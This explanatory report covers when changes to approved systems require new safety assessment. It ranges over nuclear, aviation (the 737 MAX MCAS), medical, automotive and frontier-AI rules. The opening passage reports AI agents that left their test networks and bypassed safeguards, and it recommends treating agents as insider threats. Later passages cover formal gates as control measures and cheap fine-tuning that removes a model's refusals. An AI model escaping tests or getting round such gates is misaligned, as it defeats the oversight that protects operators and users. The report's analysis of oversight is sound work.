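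Security specialists had seen similar behaviour years before. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, the head of the security company Horizon3.ai recalls an agent that left its test network in 2019 because of a misconfigured firewall. He and another specialist recommend treating agents as possible insider threats, limiting their permissions and recording everything they do on the network.

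These reports show that operators have to establish the no-bypass condition separately, by giving the agent no permission to change the gate and checking every other route out. The reports don't show how often agents bypass safeguards, because companies choose what to investigate and publish, and none of them tests FORGE or a similar gate.

### Could formal gates cover AI in general?

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much broader use of formal checks under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model.

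The case for extending such checks to general AI is that the proof needn't depend on understanding how the AI thinks. As with Simplex, the AI could be far more capable than the people who check it. AI could even help write the model and find the proofs, because a simple program can check a finished proof whoever produced it.

Some engineers already build systems like this for fields with reliable equations. Grosvenor and colleagues describe GURU, their company's system, in which learned models propose actions, fixed rules can block them, and the final decision rests on validated physics. On 100 unfamiliar aircraft shapes, GURU raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%. This suggests that strict checks can coexist with useful work, but it isn't evidence that the approach would work for an office assistant.

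The main objection is that such a proof needs an adequate model of the world, and none exists. Physics can predict a satellite's path but not what a clerk will do after reading an email. Even for ordinary software, He and colleagues have to assume that each tool behaves as described. SOTERIA stops if a tool's result contradicts its description, but by then the tool has already acted.

Supporters can reply that the model only has to set bounds on what might happen. For example, engineers can assume that an email might trigger anything its recipient can do. If a clerk can make payments alone, that assumption rules out nearly every email, but the bank can make it workable by requiring a second person to approve each payment or by having the payment system reject unknown payees. The proof would then cover payments, but still not the quality of the agent's advice.

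The objection is therefore strongest for work whose effects depend on how people respond. A very capable agent that designs circuits could work behind a formal gate, because engineers can check each circuit against a precise specification before anyone builds it. A much weaker agent that advises patients couldn't work behind one, because nobody can write down in advance which sentences are safe for every patient who might read them.

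## When a change requires new approval in regulated industries

No gate covers everything an AI agent might do, so someone has to decide which changes to an approved system require a new assessment. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices and cars have made such decisions for years. If they required a full assessment after every change, operators would avoid improvements, like the line manager who turned down a better way to run his plant. With too little review, though, a small change can invalidate an approval without anyone noticing.

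### Nuclear power plants

A US nuclear plant has a licence and a long safety analysis report, which explains why the plant is safe. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known to engineers as 10 CFR 50.59, the plant's operator may make some changes without asking the regulator. The operator works through three questions:

1. Does the modification affect a design function, the way staff or equipment perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work? If not, it isn't a "change" under the rule.
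2. Does it require new technical specifications? These are the operating limits written into the licence, such as which safety equipment must be working while the reactor runs. Only the regulator can amend them.
3. Does it meet any of eight criteria? If it does, the operator needs a licence amendment before going ahead.

Four of the criteria cover any more than minimal increase in the frequency or severity of accidents, or of malfunctions in equipment important to safety. Two cover types of accident and results of malfunctions that the report hasn't evaluated. Another protects the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last prevents the operator from getting a more favorable result by switching to a calculation method that the regulator hasn't approved for the purpose.

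Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each with its own analogue controller, and the operator replaces both with controllers that run the same software. Each pump becomes more reliable, so the change doesn't require approval under the criteria about amounts. But one bug could now stop both pumps at once. If the safety report doesn't cover that failure, the change could cause a malfunction with a different result from those in the report, and the operator needs an amendment.

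The technical specifications resemble a published operating envelope. The operator can replace a pump within those limits on its own authority, but it can't change the limits. Similarly, Simplex lets engineers replace a controller but not change the fallback's envelope.

Under an earlier, stricter version of the rule, operators needed approval for any "unreviewed safety question", which could include a very small increase in risk. In the late 1990s, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff proposed dropping that term and allowing minimal increases in risk without approval (NRC, 1999).

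Small increases can still add up, because the operator compares each change with the updated safety report, which already includes the previous changes. If "minimal" meant 5%, ten successive increases of that size would raise the risk by 63%, and none of them would trigger the criterion.

The operator also judges its own work. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change needed no amendment, and send the regulator a summary at least every two years. Inspectors can use these records to find a bad judgement, but possibly long after the plant has made the change.

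When an operator applies for an amendment, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of amendment* sets coarser criteria for whether the request raises significant hazards. These are a significant increase in the probability or consequences of a known accident, a new kind of accident, and a significant reduction in a safety margin. The criterion about new accidents doesn't depend on the size of the change.

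### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The agency issued *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) in response to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more aircraft based on old designs with many changes. Without a rule for such changes, a manufacturer could keep modifying an old design and never have to meet newer safety requirements.

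The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, or 14 CFR 21.101, therefore determines which requirements a modified aircraft must meet. Together with a related rule on new certificates, it creates three levels of change:

| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| So extensive that nearly all the work of showing compliance has to start again | Apply for a new type certificate |
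| Significant | Show that the change and the areas it affects meet current requirements, with some exceptions |
| Not significant | Show that the change and the areas it affects meet requirements, which may be older ones |

Even after a significant change to an aircraft, the manufacturer has to certify only the change and the areas it affects. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency replaced "changed product" with wording to that effect because it had never intended manufacturers to certify the whole aircraft again.

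A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if "the assumptions used for certification" are no longer valid. For example, a small aircraft's certification may be based on the assumption that its cabin is unpressurised. Pressurising the cabin would invalidate that assumption because it puts new loads on the fuselage, even if the aircraft looks the same from outside.

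Unlike the nuclear rule, 21.101 requires the regulator to consider a change together with all previous relevant design changes, so several small changes can together count as significant. But the rule works only if someone knows what the original certification assumed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, a derivative of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, by amending the existing type certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

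MCAS was originally designed to act only at high speed, and only if the aircraft was pulling high g and a sensor showed the wing at a steep angle to the airflow. It could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed poor handling near the stall at low speed as well, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the high-g condition, because a slow stall doesn't produce much g, and this meant that one faulty angle sensor could activate the system.

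Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that because of this rating, Boeing did not have to analyze more rigorously what could cause such an activation. That analysis would have given Boeing an opportunity to question the use of a single sensor.

The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but without the alarms that a faulty angle sensor would also set off. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the usual assumption of about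 four, and called the result catastrophic.

Raising the limit made this assumption much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the tilt in one activation depended on the limit and on the pilot's reaction time:

| Pilot reacts after | Tilt with a limit of 0.6° | Tilt with a limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the new limit, a pilot who reacted slowly faced more than twice as much tilt as one who reacted quickly, whereas under the old limit both faced the same amount. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the same tilt has less effect at low speed, which is why Boeing needed a larger one. But MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it, so the total tilt could exceed 2.5 degrees.

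In October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another faulty reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing had kept the "major" rating for the stronger version. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The review therefore failed at the step where someone should have checked which conclusions in the hazard assessment depended on the old limit and told everyone who had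 relied on them.

The 21.101 test alone couldn't have filled this gap. Boeing strengthened MCAS a year before the FAA certified the MAX, when the larger change that included it was already under review. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel also found that the changed-product rule dealt poorly with the cumulative effects of changes and with how systems and pilots interact.

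Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once per event, and limit its input so that pilots can counter it with the control column alone.

### Defining a broken assumption

In 2020 Congress responded to the accidents with a law on aircraft certification. The FAA then asked a committee of specialists how to improve the changed-product rule. The committee's latest report, FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), says that the current definition of "assumptions used for certification" has been hard to apply consistently. It also mentions a perception that people use the phrase as a "wild card" to call almost any change significant.

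The committee proposes to define the assumptions as the operating conditions, configurations, system architectures, behaviours, environments and intended uses under which the manufacturer showed compliance. A change would invalidate them if it introduced or altered hazards so much that the original way of showing compliance no longer worked, for instance because engineers needed new kinds of tests. Such changes include flying in icing conditions for the first time, reducing the minimum crew, and replacing a pilot with an autonomous system.

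The proposal also accounts for new software that changes what an aircraft does without any physical modification. Engineers would identify the affected areas repeatedly, widening them as they found further effects, a step much like the one the MCAS review missed.

Even so, the new definition might not have covered the change to MCAS. It concerns characteristics of the whole aircraft, such as its handling and system architecture, and Boeing could have argued that a revised limit in one function didn't change them enough to qualify. Boeing also believed that its existing hazard rating still applied. A clearer definition can help resolve disagreements about a known change, but it can't make a manufacturer re-examine a conclusion it considers settled.

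### Medical software and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company get approval for changes before making them. This suits software that learns from data, because its developers usually expect to retrain it. Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

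- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including its effects in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

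If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release a listed change without another application, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version passes. If the company wants to do something else, or the new version fails, the advance approval doesn't apply. (The EU AI Act makes similar room for changes planned in advance.)

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It shows the user how to move the probe and when the image is good enough. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later cited the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

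Suppose a plan for a heart monitor allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects at least 95% of emergencies. A new version that halves the false alarms and detects 96% of emergencies can go to hospitals without new approval. If the developers find that the software can also predict emergencies an hour ahead, they can't add that feature under the same plan. Doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm, and the FDA hasn't assessed what would happen if a prediction were wrong.

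With this method, engineers do the work once for a whole range of changes by designing for the most demanding one, but they have to know the range beforehand. If a plan permitted any change, the FDA would have nothing specific to assess.

### Software updates for cars

Carmakers can change thousands of vehicles overnight by sending them new software. *UN Regulation No 156* (UNECE, 2021), in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have a management system for these updates. Many countries agree common vehicle rules through UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe.

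The regulation links each update to the approvals it might affect. GlobalAutoRegs describes an identification number for all the software relevant to one UN regulation, such as the one on steering, and the manufacturer must know which software versions belong to that number. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must also assess whether the existing approval still applies or needs an extension after every update. A new dashboard colour scheme might not affect the approval, while an update that alters how the car steers could require the authority to review the approval. The rule also applies to updates that a mechanic installs by cable.

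This tracks dependencies more than the size of a change. A one-line update to the steering software can reopen an approval that a complete redesign of the music player would not affect. As with MCAS, though, the manufacturer has to recognise that an update affects steering, and indirect effects are easy to overlook.

The UN's new rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, cover the period after approval more closely. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. According to UN News, auditors check that the manufacturer's safety management covers the system's full life, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform on the road.

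### Permits for driverless cars in California

California instead ties its permits mainly to where and how a driverless car operates. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in April 2026, requires a manufacturer to get approval before making any of these changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
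- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction on operating conditions
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For most cars, the application must include an updated safety case and at least 25,000 miles of testing on public roads across the intended domain. Software updates aren't on the list of changes that require an application, so a manufacturer could replace the entire driving model without one if the cars kept to the same roads, speeds and hours. A separate provision covers some of these cases by letting the department suspend a permit immediately if cars have autonomous functions that the manufacturer didn't disclose.

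The department can also reduce the permitted domain after approval. It may limit the number of cars, the roads, the weather or the hours, or require a person in the vehicle. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), emergency officials can temporarily mark an area as closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

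### Waymo loses the freeways

California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The California DMV had previously enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones had begun months earlier. Its cars drove into active zones on 18 May, and the company paused freeway rides that month. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It resumed the rides later in the year.

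On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The department's spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the construction-zone incidents had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

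The order applies to both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its commercial permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then also stopped its freeway rides outside California, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The cars still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

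To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no date for a decision.

The department imposed the ban because of what the cars did on roads their permit allowed, not because of any of the seven changes on California's list. Waymo points out that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That record is compatible with the ban because an average over all roads can hide a danger to construction workers on freeways. The department could remove only the part of the envelope where the evidence of safety had failed.

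### Recording which evidence supports which claim

An older hazard rating depended on the MCAS limit, so when Boeing raised the limit, someone had to remember the connection. An assurance case, such as a safety case, can make these connections explicit by linking each claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it, often as a tree.

An entry for MCAS might have recorded the claim that an unwanted activation is no worse than "major", with links to the simulator tests, the 0.6-degree limit and the assumed reaction time. Changing the limit would then have marked the claim as open until someone rechecked it, however small the software change was.

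Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a system that does much of this work automatically. Engineers attach labels to each claim that identify its evidence, the monitors that watch its assumptions, and the estimated cost of producing the evidence again. After an update or a persistent alarm, the process runs as follows:

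1. The engineers collect the changes, incident reports and monitoring records.
2. The system follows the links and sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
3. The engineers decide which invalid and uncertain claims to deal with first, according to their cost and importance to safety.
4. They repeat the relevant proof, simulation or manual review, and record the new evidence under a new version number.

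One example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. It slows down when the radiation passes one threshold and stops for retrieval at a higher one. It also has to end its patrol before the battery runs too low. If engineers fitted a heavier sensor, the claim about the battery would need new evidence, but the claim that the robot visits its four measuring points in the right order might still be valid.

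Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment; they have designed the monitoring and the handling of later changes but not built them. Their software regenerates the argument when certain formal calculations change, but engineers still link the results of another verification tool by hand. They also cite a survey that found that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, expensive and prone to error, and that existing methods tend to flag too many claims for review. If every update flags much of the argument, engineers may start dismissing the warnings.

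AI models add the difficulty that nobody can fully specify what a learned component does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing a contract for each such component. The contract would state the conditions under which the component should work, such as sensor quality and weather, and the requirements its output should meet. Engineers would give the contract a version number and revise it along with the model, its training data, the conditions of use and the evidence from operation. The paper still lists certification over a system's lifetime as an open research problem.

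A simpler approach is to make the claim itself easy to retest. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a process in which a public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate from randomly altered inputs. If the authority allows one failure in 10,000, the certificate still holds for an updated model with a bound of one in 20,000, but not for one with a bound of one in 5,000.

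The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it can check an update that nobody has described. But Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, and their calculation assumes that certain scores are normally distributed, at least after a mathematical adjustment. Repeating the test also covers only the original range of inputs. For example, an autonomous brake tested only in daylight could pass again even if the latest version fails to recognise pedestrians at night.

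### Changes nobody foresaw

A test based on the size of a change depends on what people measure. MCAS was a small part of the MAX, but its new limit was about four times the old one. The nuclear rule avoids part of this problem by measuring the increase in risk instead of the amount of new equipment or code. But the operator still has to estimate that risk, and can't do so for a danger nobody has considered.

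Looking for broken assumptions works better when a small change has a large effect, but only if someone has written the assumption down. In the earlier bank example, the invoice agent was safe because clerks made every payment by hand. If the bank had recorded this, the accounts office's switch to automatic payment software would have reopened the approval. The nuclear criteria on new accidents and malfunctions apply even if nobody recorded the assumption, though someone still has to think of the accident.

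Under advance approval, any change outside the approved plan needs new approval, so the FDA doesn't have to predict, for example, that a heart monitor will learn to forecast emergencies. A gate that blocks any uncertified action works the same way. Of the three tests, advance approval is the safest for unexpected changes that a company makes knowingly, but it delays harmless improvements that fall outside the plan.

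| Test | Would it have reopened the MCAS rating? | What happens to an unforeseen change? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Depends on whether reviewers measure the software or the stabiliser's movement | A small change with a large effect can pass |
| Broken assumption | Yes, if someone had linked the rating to the 0.6-degree limit | Reviewers catch it if they know the assumption or can imagine the new accident |
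| Advance approval | Yes, if the plan had allowed no more than 0.6 degrees | It goes to the regulator, if the company notices that it is outside the plan |

All three tests start when someone proposes or notices a change, so they don't help if a supplier alters a component without telling anyone, if the surroundings change, or if the original approval was wrong. Only monitoring can reveal these problems, and the regulator must then be able to restrict the system quickly, as California did with Waymo.

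Monitoring can prompt action only after evidence appears, and the harm done by then depends on how severe the early failures are. Waymo's cars entered construction zones repeatedly before the ban, but the company reported no injuries or collisions in the November incident on Route 101. The first MCAS accident killed everyone on board, and the FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying until after the second.

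## What triggers a new assessment of an AI system

Most rules that require anyone to reassess a changed AI model come from developers' own safety policies. These policies concern catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and developers can rewrite them at any time. Laws in Europe and a few US states have begun to add duties. Nearly all these rules apply to models, although a new scaffold or tool can change what an agent does as much as a new model can.

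### Anthropic's rule until February 2026

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company ran quick preliminary tests on new and existing models. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to get such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- On automated tests in risky subjects, the model's results showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
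- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

A compute trigger is reached sooner when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year because computation and efficiency each triple. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would apply first. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase would take less than four months. The six-month condition helped catch gains that the automated tests might miss, such as those from a new scaffold.

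The calendar interval was originally three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In the bank's margin formula, better tests reduce the elicitation gap, but a longer interval leaves more time for capability to grow unnoticed.

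### Risk reports every three to six months

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced both conditions with a schedule. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses its models' risks and explains whether the models' benefits justify them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Each report under the policy describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous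 research counts as one of these internal models, so a new use can bring an unchanged model into the report.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any of those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

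Neither condition includes a number or mentions scaffolds, tools or fine-tuning. If Anthropic gave an existing model much better tools the day after a report's coverage date, and didn't regard the result as a significantly more capable model, the change might not appear in a report for about seven months. The current report may come out a month after its coverage date, and the next one six months after that.

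Scheduled assessments can still reveal problems that nobody has reported as a change. According to the August report, as described in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests had been off for eleven months, over 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. No new model was involved, so a trigger based only on capability would have missed the lapse.

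Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also discusses unreleased models. The company was already using one of them heavily for its own work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A rule that applied only at public release would not have required Anthropic to assess that model yet.

### What the announcement left out

Anthropic's long post announcing version 3.0 of its safety policy didn't mention that the compute trigger was gone. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found this omission by comparing successive versions of developers' safety policies with the developers' own accounts of the changes.

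Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether the developer's account included each material change. A change counts as announced if a reader of the account would learn what changed and in which direction, partially announced if the account identifies only the commitment or its general subject, and silent if it identifies neither. Zhu classified the removal of the fourfold trigger as partially announced because the developer's post gives the new risk-report schedule that replaced the trigger but doesn't mention that the trigger was dropped.

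In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers did not announce 30% of material changes and only partially announced another 34%. Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers fully announced 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment, but only 30% of those that weakened one.

These percentages depend on many judgements about what counts as material or announced. Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models helped with the first coding and did all the repeat coding. Two other models checked a sample and agreed with Zhu's codes less often on announcements than on the changes themselves. The finding about the compute trigger is much easier to check, because the post and both versions of the policy are public.

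Dropping the trigger may have been reasonable, since effective compute is a poor measure of what scaffolds add. But outsiders could check a fourfold increase more easily than whether a model is "significantly more capable". Other developers have also dropped numerical triggers. The Korean company Naver used to aim to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold. Zhu found that Naver's new policy instead calls for assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards.

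### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, relies on judgement instead. The company assesses a new frontier model's risks before its first external release, and does so again for a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

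Google DeepMind tries to include likely scaffolds in its tests, and may test more often if progress is using up its safety buffer too quickly. Zhu notes that the company used to promise it "will" update a model's safety case through further testing, but now says only that it "may" do so if necessary. A 2026 revision, version 3.1, strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened.

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* is version 2, from April 2025. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include:

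- new frontier models for external release
- agents that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones that OpenAI uses only internally
- new deployment conditions, such as releasing a model's weights, allowing customers to fine-tune it or adding significant features
- small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability

This list covers some changes around a model as well as changes to its weights, but only when OpenAI makes them. A footnote adds that a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" capability level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. According to Zhu, OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this footnote. The gpt-oss tests give some support to the footnote's assumption for one model, but they don't show that it will hold for a stronger model just below "High".

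### European law

The EU AI Act has the most explicit trigger for reassessing a changed system. The provider of a system for a "high-risk" use, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, has to assess it before putting it on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the first assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance with the act or alters the system's intended purpose.

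For systems that continue to learn, changes the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans work similarly. Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

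A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, which many different products use. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. Under its guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original training took, a fixed threshold applies instead.

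Few modifications come close to the Commission's threshold. The fine-tuning methods in Davidson and colleagues' survey typically use less than a thirtieth of the training computation needed to reach it, and a new scaffold uses none. The threshold spares thousands of small developers from rules designed for large ones, but it measures the training computation used for a change rather than its effect.

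Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which helps them show they comply with the act. Signatories must update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computation during use, new integrations and serious incidents.

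If the signatory makes the change itself, it must finish the update before offering the changed model in the EU. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code therefore requires updates both when assumptions no longer hold and on a schedule. It lists the changes that produced the largest jumps in agents' scores, but the duty falls on the model's provider, who may never see a customer's scaffold.

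Zhu reports that signatories must also assess their safety frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They must explain how and why the framework changed, but they don't have to list every commitment they have weakened.

### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

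The law doesn't give a numerical test for a substantial modification. Each large developer has to explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore raise its own threshold for reporting, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

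New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law will take effect at the start of 2027. New York's legislature amended its act to follow California's approach closely. Illinois will add a calendar trigger in 2028, when it starts requiring large frontier developers to have independent audits every year. These laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, so a business that only connects such a model to new tools has no comparable duty.

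### Three changes and who has to act

Suppose an EU bank connects its invoice agent to the payment system. The developer hasn't changed its model and may not know about the connection. Sorting and paying invoices isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the rule on substantial modifications doesn't apply. If the bank also started using the agent to judge loan applications, it could take on a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply.

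A developer that has signed the EU code would have to update its report only if such integrations undermined its overall case for the model, which one bank's tool is unlikely to do. The bank, however, must review the tool under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial companies to record, test, assess and approve changes to their computer systems, whether or not AI is involved. A reviewer who checks only that the tool makes payments correctly could miss what the agent might do with it.

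**A third party fine-tunes a model with little computation.** Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model and spends 1% of the original training computation teaching it not to refuse requests. That amount is well below the Commission's threshold, so the company doesn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model. California's law is less clear, because its definition of a frontier model counts the original training together with later fine-tuning. Even if the law covered the company, the company's revenue would be too low for it to have to publish a risk assessment.

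Under the EU code, the original developer might have to revise its report if it learned of modifications that undermined its safety case. But it can't recall released weights, so the useful assessment is the one it makes before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the developer instead offers fine-tuning as a service, it can test or refuse a customer's version. OpenAI's framework treats the decision to offer fine-tuning as a trigger, but doesn't list each customer's training run as one.

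**A provider replaces the model behind an unchanged product name.** If the new model is much more capable, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to test for dangerous capabilities, and California would require a report. These duties apply even if the product's name stays the same. If the new model is about as capable as the old one, Anthropic could wait for its next risk report.

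A customer may learn little from a developer's new assessment. For example, a report on biological weapons doesn't show a bank whether the new model will download a harmful file that the old one refused. The bank can ask the provider for a fixed model version and repeat its own tests before switching to another. If the bank's limit depends on a sound gate, it doesn't have to repeat the safety argument, but it should still check that the agent does its job.

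| Change | Who must act in December 2026 | What may go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Customer adds a payment tool | Nobody under most AI rules; an EU bank must review it as a software change | What the agent could do with the tool |
| Third party fine-tunes a model cheaply | Usually nobody; the original developer may have to update its report if it learns of a serious problem | What the fine-tuned model can do |
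| Provider replaces the model | The provider, if the model is new or substantially different | Whether each customer's limits still hold |

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

A developer can also respond to capabilities that it expects but hasn't yet measured. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met its policy's threshold for automated research. It said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

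Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic revised this definition several times in 2026 and describes the threshold as difficult to put into practice.

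The argument for acting on expectations is that by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past.

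Evidence from earlier in the year shows how uncertain such measurements are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the August report imply acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold.

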